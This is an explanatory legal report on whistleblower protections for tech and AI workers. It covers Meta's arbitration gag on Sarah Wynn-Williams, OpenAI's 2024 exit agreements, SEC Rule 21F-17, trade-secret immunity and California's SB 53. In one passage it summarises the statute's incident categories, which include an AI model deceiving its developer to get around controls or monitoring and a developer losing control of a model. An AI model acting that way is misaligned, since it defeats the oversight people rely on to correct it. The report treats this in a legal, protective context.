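The arbitrator did not rule on the fines, but warned her in April that she would probably violate the order by appearing anywhere that she knew, or should have known, the book would be on sale and her presence was likely to encourage sales. She asked the organisers of the Hay literary festival in Wales not to sell the book, and on 31 May she sat through a panel there without speaking. Meta then sought further sanctions, arguing that the publicity had increased the book's sales.

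### What an arbitrator's order can restrain

An arbitrator's power comes from the parties' agreement, so the order binds Wynn-Williams but not Macmillan or a Senate committee, neither of which agreed to arbitrate. A court would not normally excuse someone from a subpoena because of a private agreement to stay silent.

An arbitrator also cannot jail anyone for contempt. If Wynn-Williams disobeys, the arbitrator can order her to pay money. To go further, Meta would have to ask a court to confirm the order, which would turn it into a judgment the court could enforce. She lives in London, so Meta might need an English court to do this under the New York Convention, a treaty on foreign arbitration awards. The order refers to that treaty.

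These limits affect her activities in different ways:

| Activity | Does the order forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Criticising Meta in an interview | Yes, even if the criticism is true |
| Macmillan's own sales and advertising | No |
| Giving a talk on AI that does not mention Meta | Not in itself, but the talk may count as promotion if the book is on sale there |
| Discussing Meta informally with a senator's staff | Yes, in Gowen's view, though a court might refuse to enforce this |
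| Testifying about Meta at a Senate hearing | Gowen's remark does not cover it, and Meta has not said whether it considers it a breach |
| Answering questions about Meta under a court's subpoena | A court would be very unlikely to enforce the order against this |

Wynn-Williams sued Meta in federal court in California on 25 June 2026. Selendy Gay, one of the law firms representing her, says in *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2026) that she wants the judge to cancel the order and declare the non-disparagement and arbitration clauses unenforceable.

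Her main argument is that the arbitrator exceeded his powers. The rules the agreement adopted let an arbitrator grant any remedy a court could. She says no court could have issued this order because it is a prior restraint, an order forbidding speech before anyone has decided whether the law protects it. American courts very rarely allow prior restraints.

Meta has two strong replies. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, and people can validly give up some of their right to speak in a contract. Wynn-Williams answers that a court that confirmed the order would itself be restricting speech, and that she never knowingly agreed to anything so broad. Judges also will not usually set aside an arbitrator's decision just because he misunderstood the law, so she has to show that he had no power to make the order.

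She also relies on a 2022 federal law that lets workers avoid arbitration in cases relating to sexual harassment. The law covers only arbitration agreements signed before the dispute arose, so Meta can argue that any harassment dispute predated the severance agreement. She answers that the present dispute is about her disclosures, which came years later. According to her motion, another employee used the law to defeat Meta's arbitration clause in 2023. But Bloomberg Law's *Meta Manager Must Arbitrate Reprisal Claim Over Sex Bias Reports* (2025) describes a former Meta employee who had to arbitrate his retaliation claim because his lawsuit did not adequately allege that sexual harassment had occurred. An engineer whose only complaint was about an unsafe product would face the same obstacle.

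Her motion cites a 2024 labour-law ruling against a milder non-disparagement clause in another Meta exit agreement. But federal labour law does not protect supervisors, whom it defines partly by their use of independent judgment. This is probably why she says repeatedly in her complaint that she could not hire staff or approve spending on her own judgment.

The two sides argued over the order before the judge in August 2026, and the second arbitrator had scheduled a full hearing for October. On 4 December, *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) still described Wynn-Williams as under the order. She had said in a London lecture the week before that she could not discuss her own case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026).

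A temporary order that Meta won in five days has therefore restricted her for more than 20 months. She says she has turned down hundreds of invitations to speak about the book and lost paid work on unrelated subjects. Even if she wins, she will not get back the months after publication, when interviews would have sold the most copies. Still, she took Meta's money in return for a promise, and a judge could reasonably hold her to part of that promise. The order's treatment of conversations with legislators is much harder to defend, because lawmakers can learn from those conversations that a company has misled them.

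### Sattizahn, Savage and Baig

Two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to another Senate subcommittee on 9 September 2025. They had studied how people used Meta's virtual reality products, and said the company's lawyers had interfered with research on harm to children. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. Sattizahn said a manager had the recording of the interview deleted.

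Savage said that Meta avoided finding out how many of its users were under 13 because it would then have had to remove them and report fewer users to shareholders. Her point about shareholders, like Haugen's complaints to the SEC, possibly linked a warning about children to securities law.

Meta called the allegations a false narrative built on selectively leaked documents. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since 2022, and that privacy law required it to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. The hearing did not establish whether the recording was deleted as a cover-up or to comply with the law. Meta is not known to have sued either researcher.

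Attaullah Baig, a former security manager at Meta's messaging service WhatsApp, sued Meta under Sarbanes-Oxley the day before that hearing. He alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data, and that WhatsApp had failed to deal with hackers taking over more than 100,000 accounts a day. He said he had warned senior managers, including Zuckerberg, and had gone to the SEC before Meta dismissed him in February 2025.

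Meta said it had dismissed Baig for poor performance and that he was now making distorted claims about his colleagues' work. It also noted that OSHA had rejected his complaint. But a federal court can consider the claim afresh, and no verdict has been reported. If the case reaches a verdict, Baig will benefit from the contributing-factor test that the Supreme Court confirmed in *Murray*.

Baig has one clear advantage over Wynn-Williams because Sarbanes-Oxley keeps his retaliation claim out of arbitration. He is suing over his dismissal, while she is mainly defending herself against a breach-of-contract claim. The statute's ban on arbitration covers disputes "arising under" its whistleblower section, and a company can argue that its contract claim arises under the contract, even if the worker sees the claim as retaliation.

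### Former employees at the 2026 trials

Several lawsuits accusing social media companies of harming young users reached trial in 2026, and former Meta employees testified for the plaintiffs. Arturo Béjar, who had led engineering teams working on user safety and later returned as a consultant, testified in New Mexico's case against the company. Brian Boland, a former vice-president, testified in a young woman's lawsuit against Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles. Both had already criticised Meta before Senate committees, Boland in 2022 and Béjar in 2023, and neither is known to have been sued for it.

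Both seem to have testified willingly. A New Mexico court generally cannot force someone who lives in another state to attend a civil trial, so a former employee from California who testifies there in person has usually agreed to come. Lawyers can still arrange a subpoena for a deposition in the witness's home state.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was the one witness who clearly had no choice about testifying. Law360's *Meta's Zuckerberg Ordered Back For 2nd LA Social Media Trial* reports that the Los Angeles judge compelled him to testify in February and later ordered him to return for a second trial.

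The main public disputes over confidentiality concerned attorney-client privilege, not former employees' NDAs. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that Meta could not use the privilege to withhold some of its lawyers' communications with researchers about studies of teenagers. The judge found that the lawyers had advised researchers to limit or remove findings to reduce the company's legal liability, and applied the crime-fraud exception. Meta said that the discussions were routine and that nobody had destroyed any research. The ruling gave some support to Sattizahn and Savage's account of how Meta's lawyers treated research, although it was not about their own studies.

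Meta made a more direct attempt to exclude a witness that August, just before a federal trial of claims by state attorneys general. Meta calculated that the states were demanding more than $1.4 trillion, according to Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026). The company accused the states of failing to preserve evidence and asked the judge to penalize them by barring a Meta whistleblower from testifying. The judge refused, calling the request an obvious "Hail Mary attempt to eliminate a strong witness", as Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial* reports.

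She later approved a $17.1 billion settlement between Meta and 29 states. According to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, she also raised concerns at that hearing about how Meta was handling attorney-client privilege.

### Why lawsuits over testimony are rare

None of these companies is known to have sued a former employee over testimony at a hearing or trial. Witness immunity would defeat many such claims, and threatening a congressional witness can be a crime. A lawsuit would also let the witness's lawyers demand internal documents and question executives under oath. Companies have more to gain from a claim over a book or an interview, where the law protects the speaker less, especially if the claim goes to private arbitration.

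But that privacy also makes the record less reliable, because a company could bring an arbitration claim over testimony without the public finding out. Wynn-Williams's case is unusually visible because Meta published the order on its website and she later filed the details in court. The record also leaves out everyone who read a severance agreement and decided not to testify. Most of the witnesses came from one very large publicly traded company, so their experience may be a poor guide to how a private AI company would behave.

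The attempt to exclude the states' witness shows that a company will sometimes attack testimony directly, but Meta asked for a penalty against the states and did not seek money from the witness. Gowen's remark about legislators is a more serious exception to the pattern. Congressional staff usually interview witnesses informally before a hearing to decide whom to call and what to ask. If a former employee may testify but may not talk to staff first, the committee may never learn that it should call them.

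## OpenAI's exit agreements and the rules against contracts that block reporting, 2024 to 2025

Sarah Wynn-Williams gave up her right to criticise Meta in return for severance pay. OpenAI wanted a similar promise from departing staff but offered only equity they had already earned. The journalist Kelsey Piper described the terms in Vox on 17 May 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024). The exit agreement banned former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

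The secrecy clause made the ban on criticism more effective. A reporter or a congressional committee looking for witnesses could not tell whether a silent former employee had no complaints or had signed away the right to make them.

### How OpenAI got people to sign

Five days later Piper published the key documents. In one letter, OpenAI told departing staff to sign a release of claims within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested "units", the company's version of shares. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue over past events, but OpenAI's also contained the lifelong promise of silence. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fallout* (2024) recounts a conversation with a lawyer who drafts such agreements. The lawyer thought it normal to ask for a non-disparagement clause in return for equity, but did not think it fair to treat a duty to sign a release as a duty never to criticise the company.

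In two cases that Piper reviewed, the offer expired after seven days. One employee asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". Mowshowitz's lawyer considered a seven-day limit highly unusual. Seven days was probably long enough to be legal, because California gives departing staff at least five business days to consult a lawyer about a separation agreement.

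When one former employee declined to sign and looked for a lawyer, OpenAI stopped telling him that he could lose his units and instead told him that he could not sell them. OpenAI was a private company, so staff could normally sell only when it arranged a "tender offer", in which investors buy equity from employees. Someone excluded from every tender offer would still own the units but might wait years to get any money for them. The founding documents of the company that held the equity gave OpenAI "sole and absolute discretion" to reduce a dismissed employee's vested units to zero, and a similar power to decide who could take part in tender offers.

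A court might well have refused to enforce the promise of silence. A contract requires each side to give something of value, known as consideration, and letting people keep what they already own does not usually count. OpenAI could have argued that the employees had never fully owned the units, since its documents had always made them conditional on a release. Most people signed, so no judge had to decide the question.

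### Kokotajlo's refusal and the company's retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecasting, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. His vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, he told *The New York Times*, whose article NZ Herald reprinted. That was most of what he owned, and he was prepared to lose it all. His refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI but not to reveal its secrets, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied. (It still mattered in 2026, when he testified in New York under subpoena.)

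Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after Piper's first article. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then found his signature on the founding documents, dated April 2023, that contained the provision, though this does not prove that he had read every clause. By Mowshowitz's account, OpenAI had noticed the problem in February 2024, but it was still sending out the same terms on 29 April, signed by its chief operating officer.

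On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, "regardless of whether you executed the Agreement", and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms, NBC Los Angeles (2024) reported. It made an exception for mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the release covered "a majority of past employees". By August a spokeswoman was saying that OpenAI had voided the clauses for "all current and former employees" (Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024)). The August statement is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones if the mutual agreements survived. Senior people, who are likely to know the most, are also the most likely to have negotiated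 a mutual agreement.

Mowshowitz doubted that the release was legally binding, since OpenAI had received nothing in return for it. But under section 1541 of California's Civil Code, a written release can end an obligation even if nothing new is given in return. OpenAI could still have argued that its letter only stated an intention. Mowshowitz's objection that the letter made no promise about tender offers is stronger. OpenAI told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change.

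Sayidali and colleagues point out that OpenAI backed down because of press coverage; no court or regulator had forced it to.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, Right to Warn. Eleven of the signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because those laws "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

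1. Make no agreement that bans criticism over risks, enforce none that already exists, and do not punish critics by interfering with their vested equity.
2. Give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support open criticism, and let staff take their concerns to those bodies and to the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
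4. Do not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth request was the most demanding, because it would sometimes have let an employee decide that the company's secrecy no longer applied. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders distinguished trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from the much larger category of confidential information, which includes internal discussions. The number of days a safety team had to test a model, for example, is confidential but would rarely help a competitor build anything.

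OpenAI responded that its staff already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. The letter had no legal force, so a worker who wanted an enforceable right to speak still had to find one in existing law.

### The SEC's rule against impeding reports

The most useful existing rule is Rule 21F-17(a), which the SEC adopted in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act. The rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, bars anyone from taking "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against such a report breaks the rule. The rule makes an exception for certain information that comes from a lawyer's representation of a client.

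A company can break the rule even if it doesn't stop anyone from reporting. In its first case over the wording of a confidentiality agreement, the SEC (2015) fined the engineering firm KBR $130,000. KBR had warned witnesses in internal investigations that it could fire them for discussing the subject with outsiders without its legal department's approval. The SEC did not know of anyone KBR had stopped from reporting. So an NDA cannot lawfully require a worker to tell the company before reporting securities fraud to the SEC.

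The rules also apply to companies that are not publicly listed. The SEC (2023) fined Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company, $225,000. Monolith had let departing staff take part in government investigations but made some of them give up any whistleblower award. The SEC sets these awards at 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in a successful case with penalties above $1 million.

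The same month, the SEC fined the investment firm D. E. Shaw $10 million. The firm had withheld deferred pay from departing employees until they declared that they had filed no complaint with a government agency. This is probably the SEC case closest to OpenAI's, because the firm's leverage was money that employees were already expecting.

The largest penalty was for agreements with customers. According to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024), the bank asked clients to sign confidentiality agreements when it paid them more than $1,000 to resolve a complaint. The agreements let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact it themselves. Judge Selya had rejected the same distinction in the *Astra* case almost 30 years earlier.

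The SEC has continued to enforce the rule under the second Trump administration. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), about 148 employees gave up their right to whistleblower awards in return for severance pay. Foot Locker paid $148,000, although it had begun to remove the clause before the SEC contacted it and is not known to have enforced it. This was the first case of its kind under the SEC's current chair, Paul Atkins, according to Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026).

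All five companies settled, so no judge reviewed the SEC's reading of the rule in these cases. National Law Review's *Still More on Whether the SEC Exceeded Its Authority* (2024) discusses the argument that Congress never gave the SEC power to make such a rule, and cites a federal court in New York that rejected a challenge. A company might have a better chance of winning such a challenge now, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

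A bigger limitation for a safety researcher is that the rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities violations, so it doesn't cover testimony to a city council about a dangerous model. It is also up to the SEC to enforce the rule, although a worker whose employer sues over a report could cite it as a reason not to enforce the contract.

### The complaint about OpenAI

On 1 July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, asking the SEC to apply the rule to their company. The letter referred to a formal complaint and was sent on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" people, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that the company required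 staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to give up whistleblower awards. They wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing an NDA and to fine the company for each improper one.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a long-standing supporter of whistleblower laws, obtained the letter. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August that the agreements might be "stifling your employees from making protected disclosures".

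If the agreements contained these terms, the complaint was strong. The *KBR* order is a precedent for penalizing a requirement for the company's consent, and the *Monolith* order is a precedent for penalizing a waiver of awards, even at a private company like OpenAI. OpenAI could point out that it had dropped its non-disparagement clauses in May, before the whistleblowers wrote, but Foot Locker also made early changes and still received a penalty.

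The SEC is not known to have taken any action against OpenAI over the agreements. It investigates in private and often closes cases without announcing it, so the lack of known action doesn't show that it found the complaint groundless.

### Trade secrets and the limits of the immunity

A company can sue a former employee for revealing a trade secret even without a contract. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)) gives whistleblowers, including contractors and consultants, immunity from lawsuits and criminal charges under federal and state trade-secret law if the disclosure meets one of two sets of conditions.

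A worker can disclose the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The worker can also include the secret in a document filed under seal in a lawsuit or other proceeding. A worker who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation can give the secret to their own lawyer and use it in the case, on similar terms.

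Public testimony is a poor fit for almost all of these conditions. A city councillor is probably a local government official, but a witness at a televised hearing isn't speaking in confidence. A hearing about what the law ought to be is not solely an investigation of a suspected violation, and if the witness describes a reckless launch that broke no law, there may be no suspected violation at all. A confidential memo to the committee's staff would solve the confidentiality problem but not the others.

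The immunity provision also does not mention breach of contract. If a researcher sends a state attorney general confidential evidence that an AI company lied to its customers, and the evidence includes a trade secret, the company cannot win a trade-secret claim over the disclosure but could still sue under the NDA. The researcher would then need to rely on a whistleblower statute or on the public policy arguments that judges have used since *Astra*.

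Employers must mention the immunity in any confidentiality agreement made or updated since 11 May 2016, or refer to a policy that does. An employer that does neither cannot recover extra damages or legal fees under the Act from the worker who signed the agreement. Many NDAs therefore contain a paragraph about the immunity, which a worker considering speaking may want to look for.

Much safety testimony reveals no trade secret. Information is a trade secret only if it has economic value because others don't know it, and a competitor would probably gain little from learning that managers released a model before the safety team had finished its tests. The test results or testing methods might qualify.

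### The Speak Out Act

The Speak Out Act, which became law in December 2022, is much narrower than its title suggests. It stops companies from enforcing certain NDAs and non-disparagement clauses in disputes over sexual assault or sexual harassment. It applies only if the worker signed before the dispute arose, so it does not affect the settlement of an existing complaint. An engineer who says her manager harassed her and hid a failed safety test may be free to talk about the harassment but not the test.

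The three laws apply to a former employee's disclosures as follows:

| Disclosure | SEC Rule 21F-17(a) | Trade-secret immunity | Speak Out Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential report to the SEC that the company lied to investors about its tests | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |
| Confidential report to a state attorney general that the company broke a consumer law | Does not apply | Applies | Does not apply |
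| Public testimony to a city council about a lawful but dangerous release | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Interview about sexual harassment by a manager | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies, if the NDA came before the dispute |

### Copying documents

A worker's memory may not convince an investigator, and the documents that would are usually the company's property. No federal statute gives private-sector whistleblowers a general right to take them. Judges have sometimes excused workers who took documents, and two cases from the western states show roughly when they do so.

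Mary Cafasso worked for General Dynamics C4 Systems, a defence contractor in Arizona, and suspected it of defrauding the government. When she learned that the company was eliminating her job, she copied almost 11 gigabytes of data, including trade secrets, privileged legal messages and sensitive government information. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld the company's claim against her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. The judges left open whether public policy could ever excuse a whistleblower for taking documents. But they held that any such exception would not cover copying on this scale, because she would have to show why her fraud claim reasonably required the documents she took.

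Charles Matthew Erhart, an internal auditor at the San Diego bank BofI, reported suspected wrongdoing to federal regulators and supported his reports with copies of bank files. After he sued for retaliation, the bank countersued over the files. In *Erhart v. BofI* (2017), a federal judge refused to throw out Erhart's defence that public policy protected him. Erhart said that the files related to his reports and that he feared some evidence might disappear. A jury awarded him $1.5 million in 2022.

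Erhart and Cafasso had both signed confidentiality agreements, and both said they were exposing illegal conduct. The main difference was that Erhart could connect the files to specific allegations, while Cafasso had copied so much that she couldn't. A worker also has a stronger case if they came across the documents in the ordinary course of the job and gave them only to a regulator or a lawyer.

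Giving company documents to a lawyer does not fully protect a worker from a lawsuit. Timothy Loftus, who worked for the insurer Unum, took company documents and gave them to his lawyer. When Unum sued, he cited the trade-secret immunity, but in *Unum v. Loftus* (2016) a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the outset. Loftus first had to prove facts showing that the immunity covered him, such as why he had taken the documents. The judge also ordered him to return them.

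An AI researcher could therefore probably justify keeping one email that contradicts a statement to investors much more easily than keeping a folder of source code. Copying a model's weights would be almost impossible to defend. It is safer to list what exists and where, and give the list to an investigator who has the power to demand the documents. But a worker who already has copies should not delete them, because destroying evidence after receiving a subpoena, or when an investigation is likely, can be a crime.

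### Former OpenAI staff before the Senate and in court

On 17 September 2024, William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI that February, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and former employees of Google and Meta also testified. Saunders said there were long periods when security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass OpenAI's access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

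The information Saunders disclosed was probably confidential, and the trade-secret immunity would have been a poor defence because he disclosed it in public. He avoided most of the danger by not explaining how to exploit the weaknesses. Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley did not apply because OpenAI was not a listed company. OpenAI had withdrawn most of its non-disparagement clauses by then, and it is not known to have taken action against him.

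Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, was suing the company and Altman for allegedly betraying its original mission as a nonprofit. On 11 April 2025, twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, asked the judge to accept an *amicus* brief, a written argument from people who are not parties to a case. They accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots. Their lawyer was Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard professor who had also advised Frances Haugen, Fortune (2025) reported.

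One of the twelve, Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, added a three-page declaration, which is written testimony under penalty of perjury. In a passage that Fortune quotes, he called Altman "a person of low integrity" and accused him of lying to staff about how much he had known about the exit agreements.

Markov's attack on OpenAI would have plainly breached the old exit terms, and no subpoena had required it. After *Wentland v. Wass*, California's litigation privilege might not have protected a former employee in that position either. When OpenAI released former staff from those terms in May 2024, it therefore gave them more freedom to speak in court than the privilege reliably did.

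### What company policies promise

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. Its spokeswoman had already said that the policy protects employees' right to take issues to "any national, federal, state, or local government agency", according to Press Herald. This protection is broader than the SEC's rule because it is not limited to securities law. But people do not usually call a Senate committee or a city council an agency, so a witness who volunteers to testify could not safely rely on that wording. It also does not cover taking issues to nonprofit evaluators.

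Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some exit agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. That October, Anthropic added a related commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models. It would not use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns, and it would let them disclose that such a clause existed. The word "publicly" should cover criticism at a hearing, with or without a subpoena. The commitment does not release anyone from an NDA, so a witness could call Anthropic reckless but might not be free to describe an unpublished test.

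Google's code of conduct prohibits retaliation against workers who report a possible violation of the law, the code or company policy, or take part in an investigation of one. A researcher at Google DeepMind could cite it after answering a state attorney general's questions, but it would be less useful to someone who volunteered to tell legislators about a lawful product launch.

In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies, began a campaign urging leading developers to publish their full whistleblowing policies, which only OpenAI had done by then. A worker's lawyer can't easily check an unpublished policy before the worker speaks. Even a published policy may not be an enforceable contract, and employers often reserve the right to change their policies at any time. A former employee who plans to testify without a subpoena is better off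 with a signed letter from the company that names the hearing and says which promises it will not enforce.

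## California and New York laws that cover AI safety disclosures, 2025 to 2026

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Its whistleblower chapter, sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the state's Labor Code, has protected some AI staff since January 2026. Two general laws matter more for a worker who plans to testify. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code covers testimony about suspected lawbreaking at any company. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law also covers testimony about dangers that don't involve lawbreaking.

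### Whom SB 53 protects

The whistleblower chapter binds only frontier developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is *large*, and has extra duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

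In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. That list is probably out of date. SpaceX's revenue can now be counted with xAI's. Google and Anthropic each earn far more than $500 million, so each becomes a large developer once any of its models passes the computing threshold.

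Within these companies, the chapter protects a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. There are four kinds of incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death, injury or loss of property.
2. A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
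4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

This list describes the employee's job, so an employee can be covered before anything has gone wrong. A researcher who tests whether models deceive their developers is covered even if no model ever has. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that a concern should not have to end in the dramatic events listed before someone can report it, but the list does not require that.

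The definition's reach beyond safety teams is less clear. The Institute for Law & AI points out that information security staff help prevent the theft of model weights, so a broad reading could include a large share of a company's employees. A narrow reading might include only the people who work on catastrophic risks. The institute expects most employees whose work relates to AI safety to qualify, but a court may have to decide. The definition also does not mention former employees.

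### Which dangers count

A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk must be foreseeable and material and meet two other conditions.

First, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A fall in share value does not count.

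The second is cause. The model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some serious harms. If a criminal directs a model to attack a hospital network, the attack has human oversight and falls outside the definition, no matter how many patients die. If a chatbot encouraged hundreds of users to kill themselves, their deaths would not qualify either, because they would come from separate incidents.

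The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the risk exists, not proof. Luskin gives this too little weight when she writes that whistleblowers would have to show a foreseeable and material risk. Even so, a company's lawyers could ask why the researcher expected more than 50 casualties and not 30, and few researchers could answer very precisely.

The whistleblower chapter of SB 53 covers "foundation models", which means general-purpose models of any size, while most of the law concerns frontier models. Safety staff at a frontier developer can therefore report a danger from one of its smaller models.

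### Reports, contracts and remedies under SB 53

A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Luskin notes that the text does not specify whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. This makes little practical difference, because the federal Attorney General is a federal authority.

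Her doubt about Congress is more serious, and the Institute for Law & AI shares it. SB 53 does not define "federal authority", and a judge might read it to mean an agency but not a member of Congress. The law's list of who may receive a protected report plainly leaves out state legislatures, city councils, outside evaluators and the press. California's Attorney General may pass an employee's report to the legislature, so lawmakers could still learn of the danger, though not directly from the employee.

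SB 53 also bars a frontier developer from adopting, enforcing or entering into any policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making one of these reports. Because the ban includes enforcement, it applies to old NDAs as well as new ones. A separate clause forbids entering into a contract that prevents disclosures protected by section 1102.5, which include some testimony. That clause does not forbid enforcing an existing contract, so it may not help a witness who signed before 2026.

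Large frontier developers must run an internal channel through which covered employees can report dangers anonymously. The company must update the employee on its investigation every month and share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, excluding anyone the report accuses. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but they need reasonable cause to have a retaliation claim. A company that identifies an employee who reported in good faith but without reasonable cause could therefore punish that employee without violating this section of the law. The Institute for Law & AI adds that nothing expressly prohibits a company from trying to identify who sent an anonymous report.

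An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees, with a standard of proof that favours workers. A quick court order may be the most valuable remedy. A judge must grant appropriate temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and must consider whether its conduct would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal. A dismissed researcher could ask to return to work under such an order, although the law's text does not mention reinstatement.

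Luskin criticises SB 53 for not mentioning back pay or damages, and notes that it permits arbitration clauses. The law's remedies add to those in other state laws, so a worker may be able to claim damages under those laws, but this is open to legal dispute, which a clearer statute would have avoided.

### How section 1102.5 differs

FindLaw reproduces section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law. It differs from SB 53's main provision, section 1107.1, in almost every respect:

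| | Section 1102.5 | Section 1107.1 (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | All | Frontier developers |
| Workers | All employees | Covered employees |
| Subject | A suspected breach of a statute, rule or regulation | A danger from a catastrophic risk; a suspected breach of SB 53's transparency rules |
| Outside recipients | Government and law enforcement agencies; any public body holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry | The Attorney General; federal authorities |
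| Testimony | Expressly protected | Not mentioned |
| Secrecy terms | Bans rules, regulations and policies that prevent disclosure | Also bans contracts |
| Trade secrets | Does not stop employers from acting against workers who reveal them | No such exception |
| Refusing to take part | Protected if the activity would break the law | Not mentioned |
| Relatives who are employees | Protected from retaliation | Not mentioned |
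| Penalty | Up to $10,000 for each violation, paid to the employee | None of its own |

Section 1102.5 protects an employee who testifies before a public body, with or without a subpoena, if the employee reasonably believes that the testimony reveals a violation of the law. The term "public body" almost certainly covers state legislative committees and probably covers city councils.

Section 1107.1 protects disclosures about catastrophic risks even when no law has been broken, but it does not cover testimony to a legislature. Between them, the two laws protect a safety researcher who tells California's Attorney General about a lawful but catastrophic danger, or who tells a legislative committee about a breach of law. Neither protects a researcher who tells the committee about the lawful danger.

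Testimony in a private lawsuit is harder to classify. A court holding a trial might be a "public body" conducting a "hearing", but a deposition usually happens in a lawyer's office without a judge. A California employee fired over a deposition would do better to rely on *Petermann*, the 1959 decision about the union agent who refused to lie.

SB 53 still helps witnesses indirectly, because it imposes new legal duties on companies. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, avoid materially false statements about those risks, and report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Each breach can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. According to the Institute for Law & AI, section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports such a breach, including those outside the safety team.

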